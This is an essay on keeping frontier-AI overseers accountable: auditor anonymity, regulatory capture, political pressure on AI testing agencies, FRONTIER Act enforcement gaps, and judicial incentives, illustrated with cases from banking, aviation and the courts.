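In *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), the law professor Jeffrey Dunoff and the political scientist Mark Pollack argue that the designers of an international court can maximise only two of three things: the judges' independence, their accountability to governments, and the visibility of each judge's votes. Accountability here mainly means that governments decide whether a judge serves another term.

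A judge who wants another term has a reason to vote the home government's way if that government can see the judge's votes and controls the renewal. The court's designers can prevent this by hiding the votes or abolishing renewal. If they do neither, they have to accept a less independent judge.

Judges on the EU Court of Justice serve six-year terms that governments can renew, but they deliberate in secret and issue a single judgment, which lists the judges who took part without revealing who disagreed. Judges on the European Court of Human Rights publish their dissents. Since 2010 each has served a single nine-year term, so no government can reward or punish them by deciding whether to reappoint them.

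Hiding votes doesn't protect judges completely. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a member of the World Trade Organization's appeals body. It cited several collective decisions that Chang had helped to reach, without having to identify which parts he had written.

The trilemma is also less strict than it seems. Visible votes threaten judges' independence because the governments that see the votes also control renewal, and often have an interest in the cases. If a neutral panel decided on renewals, judges could vote openly with less fear, and the panel could still refuse to renew incompetent ones.

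In an AI audit, the developer is often that audience. It reads the report, and it decides whether to hire the auditor again.

### Who would see the names in an AI audit?

The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law both require each compliance audit report to list the personnel involved and include the signature of the lead auditor, who certifies the results. The lead auditor signs the report itself, as in Britain. AI auditors also face none of the inspections that may have left American accountants little room to improve, so a signature could affect them more than it did the accountants.

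Neither law lets a developer redact a compliance audit for privacy, so names should normally stay in the public version. But both allow redactions for public safety, which a developer might use to remove the name of an auditor who had received death threats.

By contrast, IVO reports carry the lead partner's signature but need not list staff. The public version may omit personally identifiable information, which presumably includes the partner's name.

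| Report | What the developer sees | What the public sees | What the government sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois compliance audit | All names | Names, unless a reason for redaction applies | The same redacted version as the public |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | All names | Names, unless a reason for redaction applies | Probably all names |
| FRONTIER Act assessment by an IVO | The lead partner's name | Possibly no name | The lead partner's name and contact details |

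The entry for the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit is uncertain because the bill is inconsistent. One clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary of Commerce an unredacted copy of anything it redacts, while two others mention only a redacted copy.

The Illinois law has a more serious problem because officials receive only the redacted report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the full one. A developer that hid an auditor's name from the public, even for good reason, would therefore hide it from officials too. The Illinois General Assembly apparently expected officials to obtain some full reports, since the law exempts those from public-records requests, but the law gives no procedure for getting them. If auditors had to send the list of names directly to the agency, officials would have the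 names without making them public.

In all three cases, the developer learns the auditors' names. Hiding them would be impractical, because the developer has to let the auditors into its offices and check them for security risks. But it doesn't have to know who insisted on which finding. Auditors could follow the EU Court's practice of listing everyone who took part and issuing one conclusion. They could also lodge a sealed record of each person's view with a disciplinary body, which would open it if the report later proved misleading. The body could then punish anyone who had deleted a finding and clear anyone who had objected.

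Anonymity within an audit team would help an individual auditor more than an auditing firm, because a developer that dislikes a report can hire another firm without knowing who wrote it. It is therefore no substitute for taking the choice of auditor away from the developer.

The personnel lists also treat junior staff and the lead auditor alike, although the lead has much more control over the conclusion. A junior evaluator named in a harsh report may worry that it will hurt a future job application to the developer. I think it would be better to publish the lead auditor's name and give the full list only to the regulator. Outsiders could then no longer check the junior staff for conflicts of interest, so the regulator would have to do it.

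### Naming the person who decides and protecting those who object

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar division for major decisions about frontier AI, such as whether to release a model. An independent supervisor would read the full record of each decision. The public would get a summary that names the person responsible and shows whether they overrode a warning and whether anyone objected. The supervisor would keep the objectors' names confidential, so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it.

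The proposal is mainly about developers, but it would also suit overseers. Suppose an analyst at the Commerce Department recommends suspending a dangerous model and a senior official decides against it. The public would learn the official's name and that someone had objected, while an inspector general could also learn the analyst's name.

This exposes the person with the most power the most. It also lets somebody notice retaliation. If objectors were anonymous even to the supervisor, nobody outside the organisation could notice if three of the four people who objected last year had since lost their jobs.

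But an objector usually has more to fear from a manager than from the public, and the manager was probably there when the objection was made. OpenAI knew who the three safety researchers it dismissed this autumn were, and would have known even if a summary had omitted their names. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this problem. They want objectors to be people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead, and compare them to workers on a Toyota assembly line, who may stop the line without punishment. These protections matter more than confidentiality, but they are harder to enforce because a manager can find another reason not to promote someone.

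The person named may also become over-cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that people with too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend, while those with too little can treat being named as a formality. For a developer's manager, the easiest decision to defend might be a delay, which could be good for safety. For a regulator, it might be to take no action against a popular product. The summary should therefore name the official responsible for deciding not to act, as well as for deciding to intervene. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions like these, which gives them an interest in wider record-keeping.

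Confidentiality also deprives objectors of credit. An evaluator who correctly warned about a dangerous model would benefit if future employers knew, and so would the employers. The supervisor could let objectors reveal their own names whenever they chose. This might weaken the protection for those who stayed anonymous, because if most objectors on a small team came forward, others could work out who the rest were. A fixed delay like the Federal Reserve's five years would avoid that problem, but that is a long time in AI, and an objector may have left the field by then.

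## What keeps regulators from serving the industry or their political superiors?

Suppose an analyst at a public agency warns that a new model is dangerous, and the agency does nothing. The official in charge may be hoping for a job at the developer, or may have had a call from the White House. Outsiders see the same inaction in both cases, but the remedies differ. A ban on later jobs in the industry addresses the first problem and a fixed term that protects the official from the president addresses the second, but neither addresses both.

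### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want, because a few companies each have far more at stake than any one citizen. Suppose a safety rule would cost six developers $100 million each and be worth $5 each to 300 million people. The public would gain $1.5 billion and the companies would lose $600 million, but hardly anyone will spend an afternoon campaigning for $5, while every company can afford a team of lobbyists. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States where farmers owned more trucks tended to allow heavier ones, although the railways wanted low limits to reduce competition from trucks.

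Lobbyists sell access as well as arguments. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. The lobbyists' revenue fell by about 24% when their senator left office, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection.

The prospect of a later job in industry can influence regulators more subtly. In *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó explains that it can work in either direction. An official who wants an industry job may go easy on future employers, but may also want to look tough and well informed, because companies hire people who know how regulators think. The evidence is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that other inventors cited those patents less. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers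 at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms defending companies had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively. An AI evaluator could attract an employer either by doing it favours, as a patent examiner can, or by showing skill, which is mainly what a trial lawyer has to offer.

An agency also depends on the industry for information. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that the more complex an industry is, the fewer experts exist outside it, and the more its regulator has to rely on what companies say. An agency that can't run a frontier model without the developer's help is close to the extreme case.

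The last route is a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls "cultural capture". Officials adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire them or simply know them well. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind and became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes something similar in *Reflections on AISI*. Irving had assumed that most technical safety research belonged inside AI companies and later attributed this partly to "AI lab blinders". Irving writes that groupthink and cultural preferences confine the companies' safety work to a narrow range of strategies. An official who arrives with that outlook could overlook the other strategies without being bribed.

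Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, as a way the industry shapes policy. Thirteen named direct advocacy, and ten named influence over academics. The interviews record what these experts suspect, and don't measure how much industry influence changed any rule.

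### How to tell capture from other failures

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn that people often allege capture without proving it. A decision that helps an industry may result from a small budget, a sincere view of the public interest or an honest mistake. They ask an accuser to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately caused the change.

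Suppose an agency cuts its testing period for new models from six weeks to two after several meetings with developers. The meetings alone are weak evidence that the agency is serving the industry. An accuser would also have to show that two weeks of testing misses dangers that six would reveal, and that the agency would have kept the longer period without pressure from the developers. Carpenter and Moss care about this because mistaking the cause leads to the wrong remedy. If the agency had cut the period because it lacked staff, a ban on meetings would leave it with even less information.

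### Pressure from above

Without persuading an official, a president or minister can appoint somebody more agreeable, dismiss the current official, cut the budget, give the work to another agency or forbid publication.

In the late 1970s the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed limits on television advertising to children. Advertisers and food companies defeated the proposal by lobbying Congress, without capturing the commissioners. In 1980 Congress let the agency's funding lapse, which briefly closed it, and passed a law blocking the proposal.

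However, officials are often right to follow elected superiors. A president who campaigned on lighter regulation may lawfully ask an agency to write lighter rules, and voters can judge the result. Such an order becomes a problem when it changes a test result, protects a particular company or stays secret. Dragu and Polborn describe officials restraining their superiors by withholding effort from an unlawful policy, but this doesn't help when a superior wants a developer left alone, because withholding effort serves that aim.

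Protecting regulators from dismissal by politicians may also make it harder to remove those who start serving the industry.

### Banks with two examiners

The best evidence of how regulators differ comes from American banks with two regulators. State and federal agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months. Because the order is usually set by the calendar, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi could compare how different examiners judged the same bank in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). The examiners rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure).

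Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Under federal examiners, banks also reported worse loans and held more capital against losses. In states where the gap between the examiners was wider, more banks failed and fewer repaid government emergency aid.

Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks, although the pattern resembles capture. The examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, which a strict rating could hurt by reducing lending, and some of the difference in ratings came from having fewer resources. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study shows that leniency did harm but not that banks deliberately caused it. The leniency didn't lead to any punishment either. A generous rating within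 an examiner's discretion breaks no rule, and depositors couldn't have noticed the pattern themselves because the ratings are confidential.

### Inspectors who moved to KPMG

The leak of the PCAOB's inspection plans to KPMG was a clear case of the revolving door causing a breach. KPMG had been doing badly in the board's inspections. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official, who brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB official, passed Sweet more information and then joined KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the board and wanted a job at the firm, supplied later lists, and in early 2017 he left Holder a voicemail saying he had the "grocery list".

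The scheme ended because one KPMG partner refused to go along with it. Her colleagues had treated the list as an advantage, but when she learned from it that inspectors would review one of her audits, she reported the tip and exposed them.

The SEC fined KPMG for this breach, KPMG dismissed five partners, and prosecutors charged six people. Judges sentenced David Middendorf, who had led audit quality at KPMG, to a year and a day in prison, Wada to nine months and Holder to eight. Sweet and others who cooperated avoided prison. The legal basis for such sentences weakened in 2022, when a federal appeals court held in a case about leaked health-care payment rates that a regulator's confidential plans were not "property" under the federal fraud laws. A legislature that wants AI regulators to make surprise checks should therefore set a specific penalty for leaking the list of checks.

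### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to certify parts of their own aircraft. About 1,500 employees on Boeing's payroll could approve designs or check compliance on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. Congress had encouraged delegation because the agency could not hire enough engineers to do the work itself.

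Boeing's 737 MAX carried new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it before the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. A House committee investigation found that some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known of safety concerns and failed to pass them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, about four in ten respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists after Boeing objected.

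The FAA was open to capture in several ways at once. It depended on Boeing's knowledge, the people acting for it had careers at Boeing, and some of its managers seem to have shared the company's priorities. The delegation was lawful public policy, so the arrangement could fail without anyone breaking a rule.

Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and victims' families, to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had breached the settlement, but they later made a new deal with the company, and a judge dismissed the case at their request in November 2025. Boeing's board fired the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who later paid $1 million to settle charges of misleading investors. Prosecutors charged no FAA officials and only one Boeing pilot, Mark Forkner, whom a jury acquitted of deceiving the FAA.

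In 2020, Congress changed the rules on delegation to require the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it, and to let it fine a company whose managers interfere with them. The same problem could arise in AI wherever an agency relies on a developer's own safety team. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a compromise for groups that would respond to reports of dangerous AI capabilities. Developers' technical staff could serve in rotation, subject to recusal rules, but a group examining a loss of control would be independent of the developer that reported it.

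### The US centre that tests AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal body that tests frontier models. It cannot make developers report incidents or obey its findings, so it is more an evaluator than a regulator. But how its superiors have treated it is the best available guide to how a stronger American agency might fare.

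The centre began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute. According to Insurance Journal (2025), its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, and left in February 2025. She now works at Anthropic, according to a biography from the nonprofit Concordia. The move fits the revolving-door pattern, but she left just after a new president took office, and no public evidence suggests that the agreements were lenient.

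In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it a new mission. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) criticises its role as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and its task of guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. An agency that promotes an industry while testing its products has an inherent conflict of interest. The FAA had a similar dual mission until 1996, when, after a fatal crash, Congress removed its duty to promote aviation.

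The centre's leadership then became unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, but within days the White House asked Burns to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had just realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. A department official told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) only that the department had decided to go in another direction. Chris Fall took over but left after three months. Arvind Raman, head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then became acting director, according to Bennet (2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

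A former employee of a developer could be biased toward it, so some caution about Burns was reasonable, but recusal from decisions about Anthropic would have dealt with that risk. If the feud was the real reason, the remaining staff also learned from the dismissal that the White House cared which companies they seemed close to.

In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The stated reason was a new executive order that gave security agencies a larger role in testing. Officials also had the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

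Although silence about a model's faults benefits the company that made it, by Carpenter and Moss's test the evidence points to political direction rather than capture. The instruction apparently came from security officials who wanted more control over testing. Companies feared that those officials might delay their releases, and OpenAI had been urging officials to preserve the centre's power. This doesn't prove that the centre was independent of the industry beforehand, because a company may well prefer a lenient tester to a strict one.

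Members of Congress raised the matter, with little effect. On 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican like the president, asked in a letter that the centre be free to publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Other members began asking questions in August. The centre was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its own offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Supporters of the change hope it will bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear it will let politicians soften findings.

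Money is another means of control. The centre received $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, although its work had grown. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, concedes that the centre needs more money and that its experts could easily earn more in industry. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would make the centre permanent and give it $20 million a year, though he thinks the right figure is nearer $100 million. Making the centre permanent would stop a Commerce Secretary from abolishing it, but would not end an order to keep quiet unless the law also required publication.

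Staff are also vulnerable to dismissal. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* points out that virtually all of the institute's employees were on probation in early 2025, which made them much easier to dismiss than most federal employees. The feared dismissals did not happen, but a new agency will always have many recent recruits, so it will be easiest to intimidate in its first years.

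### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute has a far larger annual budget, about £66 million (Mint, *AI oversight*), but no more power to demand access to models. It relies on developers' goodwill to see them before release (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

In autumn 2026 the institute found that it also depended on a foreign government. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute said in September that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A month later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including one of Google's. If the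 models had remained unavailable, a large budget and sound conflict-of-interest rules would not have enabled the institute to test them.

The institute's conflict-of-interest rules for its chair are unusually thorough. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, held shares in Anthropic and other AI companies when he took the job in June 2023. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), he sold his Anthropic stake at its value on the day he started, so he gained nothing from the company's later growth. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a stake in, and out of his investment firm's decisions on companies within the institute's remit.

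Rules about owning shares don't prevent regulators from sharing the industry's outlook. The AI Security Institute advertises that its leaders have included former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it could hardly test frontier models without such people. One of them, Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, became the institute's vice-chair in September and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her two posts let the institute take its findings directly to ministers, but may also make it more awkward for the institute to contradict ministers in public.

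Parliament has had some success in exposing a conflict elsewhere in British AI policy. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it involving AI. On 4 September the chair of a parliamentary committee called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the government what checks it had made (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford soon resigned as ARIA's chair, though The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that the government asked him to stay until 6 November. The committee had no power to dismiss anybody, but the conflict it raised was specific and easier for the public to understand than a softened safety test would be.

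In a similar case in California, Tino Cuéllar co-led the state's working group on frontier AI policy, whose report influenced SB 53. He later became a trustee of Anthropic and then joined the company, as Anthropic announced. This doesn't show that the working group's advice favoured Anthropic. Strict bans on such moves could leave governments with worse advisers, because the people who understand the subject well enough to advise a government are often those developers most want to hire.

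The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it lacks the legal independence that EU law gives data protection authorities. Its staff can investigate a developer, but the commissioners, who are politicians, decide whether to fine it. In 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, so commissioners may have to weigh a fine on OpenAI against possible harm to the EU's car exports.

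Under EU staff rules, an official who takes a new job within two years of leaving must tell their former institution, which can forbid the job if it relates to the official's last three years of work and conflicts with the institution's interests. Former senior officials may not lobby their old colleagues for at least a year.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that developers had received privileged access while experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers attended special workshops with the experts in charge, while civil society groups had fewer chances to speak. This access gave developers a way to influence the code, but it doesn't prove that they succeeded. The final code still called for external evaluations of the riskiest models, and Meta refused to sign it.

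The AI Act provides one useful check on inaction by the AI Office. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The office doesn't have to act on the alert, but it can't later claim that it wasn't warned.

### Would the FRONTIER Act expose a regulator who does nothing?

The FRONTIER Act would put most federal power over frontier developers in the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the rules and license IVOs, the private bodies that assess the largest developers. The House text does not require Senate confirmation for the Under Secretary or provide a fixed term or protection against dismissal. Because the Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure, a president who wanted a developer left alone would need to persuade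 only the Secretary.

Only the Secretary could order a developer to suspend a dangerous model. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish a disagreement. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, these orders would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from a president who might use safety as a pretext to punish them through another agency. But if the Secretary refused to act on such a risk, no other federal official could step in on that ground.

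Most of the bill's checks apply only to an official who acts.

| Check | When the official acts | When the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for an emergency order | The Secretary must state the facts and reasons | No reasons required |
| Expiry after 45 or 90 days | The Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew a final order | The order lapses, and the Secretary must tell Congress why within seven days |
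| Six-monthly reports to Congress | A list of orders and their outcomes | A report with no orders in it |
| Yearly review by the Government Accountability Office | A count of licensed IVOs | A shortage of licensed IVOs becomes visible |
| Opt-in by state attorneys general | They receive the same reports and can sue developers | They may know about warnings that federal officials ignored |

Expiry therefore exposes only a Secretary who acts and then stops. The six-monthly reports don't expose one who never acts, because a report with no orders looks the same whether the Secretary received no warnings or ignored five. If the Secretary never acts, there is also no emergency order for a court to review.

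The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could also expose an Under Secretary's failure to license any IVOs. The largest developers don't have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting a licence, so an Under Secretary who kept finding fault with applicants could postpone independent verification indefinitely. The GAO's yearly report would show that no licences had been granted. The GAO's head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress, so the Commerce Secretary would have little influence over the report. The bill doesn't require the GAO to judge whether the Under Secretary or the Secretary responded properly to warnings, though Congress could request that separately.

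State attorneys general are the bill's best check on a passive Secretary. Those who opt in would receive incident reports and IVOs' assessments and referrals. On a natural reading, the referrals include urgent ones about an imminent catastrophic risk. Illinois's attorney general could then know that the Secretary had received such a warning and that nothing had happened a week later. The attorney general might not be free to publish the warning, but could press the Secretary privately or alert Congress.

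Their power to do anything else is limited. They could sue a developer for hiding records from its IVO or for failing to report an incident. But the bill's section on IVOs sets no penalty for running a model with unacceptable risks, and only the Secretary could stop a developer from doing so. A developer that gave its IVO full access and honestly reported that it would ignore the advice might owe no penalty, unless it broke its own framework or the Under Secretary's regulations required corrective action.

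A small amendment would close much of the gap. It could require the Secretary to decide within ten days of each IVO referral whether to issue an order, and to record the decision with reasons. Congress would receive the decision either way, with secret details in an annex. A nervous Secretary might then issue orders on weak evidence, but a needless order lapses within weeks and the developer can challenge it. The requirement would be less effective if Congress ignored the reports, as the months of unanswered questions about CAISI suggest it could.

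### One enforcer or several?

Overlapping oversight appears to have value even when nobody is corrupt. Where banks had two examiners, the second downgraded some that the first had passed, and because the two alternated, researchers could measure how much their ratings differed.

But an enforcer who knows that others could bring a case may wait for them. Suppose a case costs an enforcer 1 in staff time and political trouble, and each enforcer values seeing somebody bring it at 4. A lone enforcer brings it. With several, each does equally well by acting or waiting when the chance that nobody else acts is exactly one quarter. If each of n enforcers acts with probability a, that condition is

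(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/4,

and the chance that nobody at all acts is (1 − a)ⁿ. With two enforcers, each acts 75% of the time, and nobody acts 6% of the time. With ten, each acts only 14% of the time, and nobody acts 21% of the time.

Now suppose that each enforcer also has a 30% chance of being captured, independently of the others, and that a captured enforcer never acts.

| Number of enforcers | Chance that nobody acts if none can be captured | Chance that nobody acts if each may be captured |
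|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 6% | 9% |
| 3 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 | 21% | 21% |

With two enforcers, an honest one can no longer risk waiting and always acts, so a case fails only if both are captured. With three or more, the honest ones act just often enough to make up for the captured ones. In this invented example, having two enforcers is better than having either one or ten.

The result depends on the enforcers being captured independently. The federal attorney general, the Commerce Secretary and the Under Secretary all answer to the same president, so they count roughly as one enforcer when it comes to political pressure. The Justice Department has also tied its prosecutors more closely together through a new task force on AI, which can ask other units to notify it when they seek to open an investigation and before they finalise a settlement, according to Bracewell's *The Implications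 Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This avoids duplicated work but also gives political appointees a convenient moment to stop a case. The task force's brief includes supporting American leadership in AI, so a prosecutor might expect some reluctance from it, although nothing suggests that it has blocked a case so far.

State attorneys general add independence because most are elected. Many are also ambitious, which makes them less likely to wait than the calculation assumes. Mississippi's attorney general sued the tobacco companies in 1994, when the federal government had not, and other states followed. In 1998 the companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. The industry could still use campaign donations to win over attorneys general, but it would have to win over many of them.

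Duplication is the more likely problem in a popular case. Apparently nothing in the bill would stop two states from suing over the same violation, so a developer that withheld records for 30 days could face a claim for up to $30 million from each. Fear of duplicate claims might lead it to send every office so many reports that the serious ones would be hard to find. Pausing state cases during a federal suit would prevent some duplication, but it risks letting a weak federal suit block them, as described earlier.

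States are more likely to wait for one another when a case is technical and has no visible victims, such as one where an IVO never got to see a developer's monitoring logs. Few state offices employ anyone who could explain why the logs matter, and each office could assume that a larger state was looking into it. The states could take turns as lead enforcer for each developer, somewhat as the bank examiners do. The lead state would have a deadline to sue or explain in writing why not, and after that any other state could bring the case. If the lead did nothing, there would be a record of which state had failed to act.

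## What holds judges to the law in frontier AI cases?

When an attorney general sues a frontier developer, the judge who hears the case personally risks less by breaking the rules than almost any other overseer. The US Constitution lets federal judges serve for life "during good Behaviour" and forbids Congress to cut their pay. A party who loses because a judge ignored the law can't sue the judge for damages, even if the judge acted maliciously. In Becker and Stigler's formula, a judge's stake in any one ruling is close to zero.

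Judges are deliberately protected from losing their salaries or being sued over their rulings. Otherwise, they would have a reason to rule for the president or a rich AI developer. But this also protects judges who are lazy or biased. Removing a federal judge takes impeachment by the House and conviction by two-thirds of the Senate, which happened only eight times between 1789 and 2024, mostly over corruption or lying. Other judges handle lesser misconduct and can reprimand a colleague or temporarily stop assigning them new cases, but they dismiss complaints that merely dispute a ruling.

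### What judges want

If judges can't earn more by ruling well or lose their jobs by ruling badly, something else must explain how hard they work and how they vote. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *What Do Judges and Justices Maximize?* (1993) that judges want what everybody else wants. He said they value leisure, prestige, the good opinion of colleagues and lawyers, and the pleasure of deciding, and they dislike having a higher court reverse them. In his account, they follow legal rules partly for the same reason chess players follow the rules of chess, which is that cheating would spoil the game.

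A judge facing 40,000 pages of safety records may therefore look for a procedural reason to end the case early. *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, which Posner later wrote with Lee Epstein and William Landes, argues that policy preferences alone can't explain why an ideologically divided Supreme Court decides more than 30% of its cases unanimously. Dissenting takes time and annoys colleagues, but political scientists had often assumed that judges simply vote for the policies they prefer, without weighing such burdens. An article from LSE (2013) adds that justices who cared only about policy would want to hear more cases, not fewer.

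*How Judge Posner Thinks Judges Should Think* (National Review Online, 2008), a review of Posner's later book *How Judges Think*, objects that the book offers much less insight into how judges think than into how Posner would like them to. The theory does have a similar weakness, because it lists so many motives that almost any ruling fits one of them. A judge who quickly dismisses an AI case may want more leisure or may just think the case is weak.

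Some of judges' motives can be tested. Twice a year the federal courts publish the names of judges who have left motions undecided for more than six months. Judges face no penalty for being listed, yet de Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman found in 2020 that they decided many more motions in the week before each deadline than at other times. Judges evidently want to avoid embarrassment even though they have life tenure. The list wouldn't hurry a judge reviewing an emergency order on an AI model, because the order would expire long before the case reached the list.

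### Judges who face voters

Voters can remove many state judges from office. Trial judges in Illinois, California and New York face election or retention votes, and attorneys general in those states could bring cases under the state AI laws.

Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 Pennsylvania cases from the 1990s that ended in a conviction for aggravated assault, rape or robbery. Pennsylvania's trial judges serve ten years and then face a yes-or-no vote with no opponent, so they should feel about as little electoral pressure as any elected judge. The sentences they gave still got longer as the vote approached. Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of extra prison time to this effect, or an average of 30 to 45 days per case.

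They argue that voters know almost nothing about judges, so a single notorious case can decide a vote, and the notorious cases are nearly always lenient ones. A newspaper will report that a robber released early has robbed someone else, but it has much less to report when a judge keeps a harmless person in prison for an extra year. So even judges who are already stricter than their voters would like have a reason to become stricter.

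Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, use Pennsylvania sentencing data to reach a different conclusion. They find that before an election, judges known for leniency give harsher sentences and judges known for strictness give lighter ones. The average increase may therefore hide lighter sentences from some judges. In both accounts, the date of an election affects sentences, though it should not.

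In an AI case, the bias would depend on what voters notice. After a disaster, they would remember the judge who had dismissed the state's lawsuit against the developer a year earlier, but few would hear of a judge who had fined a careful company. If the dispute were over missing audit records and nobody had been hurt, voters would probably notice neither mistake.

### Judges who own shares in a party

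Since 1974, federal law has barred judges from hearing a case if they, their spouse or their minor child has a financial interest in a party, "however small" (ABA Journal, *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies*). The rule is clear enough that anyone with a list of the judge's shares and the names of the parties can spot a breach.

Many judges broke the rule anyway. The Wall Street Journal investigation *131 Federal Judges Broke the Law* (Grimaldi, Jones and Palazzolo, 2021) found 685 lawsuits from 2010 to 2018 in which a judge or the judge's family held shares in a company involved. According to CREW's *Justice Roberts gets it wrong*, 61 of the judges traded shares in a party during the case.

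The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves* reports that about two-thirds of the rulings favoured the judge's financial interest. That doesn't prove the shares swayed anyone, because large companies also win many of their cases before judges who own none of their shares. A fair test would compare the two groups. The Daily Beast's *131 Judges Broke Law by Overseeing Cases With Conflict of Interest* reports that many judges said they hadn't known of the conflict, and that 56 notified the parties only after the reporters contacted them.

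The courts had already introduced software to catch such conflicts after a similar newspaper investigation in 2006, according to Northeastern University's *Federal judges’ financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system*. But the software can only check the holdings a judge enters. The rule was clear and the breaches were provable, but hardly anybody outside the courts could easily see the lists, so q, the chance of detection, stayed low.

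Congress responded in May 2022 with the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act. It requires the courts to put judges' financial disclosures in a searchable online database, normally within 90 days of filing, and requires judges to report share trades above $1,000 within 45 days. The Act makes it easier to detect when a judge has heard a case despite a financial conflict, but it adds no penalty for doing so. The main consequence is still that a court may reopen the judgment, which burdens the parties more than the judge.

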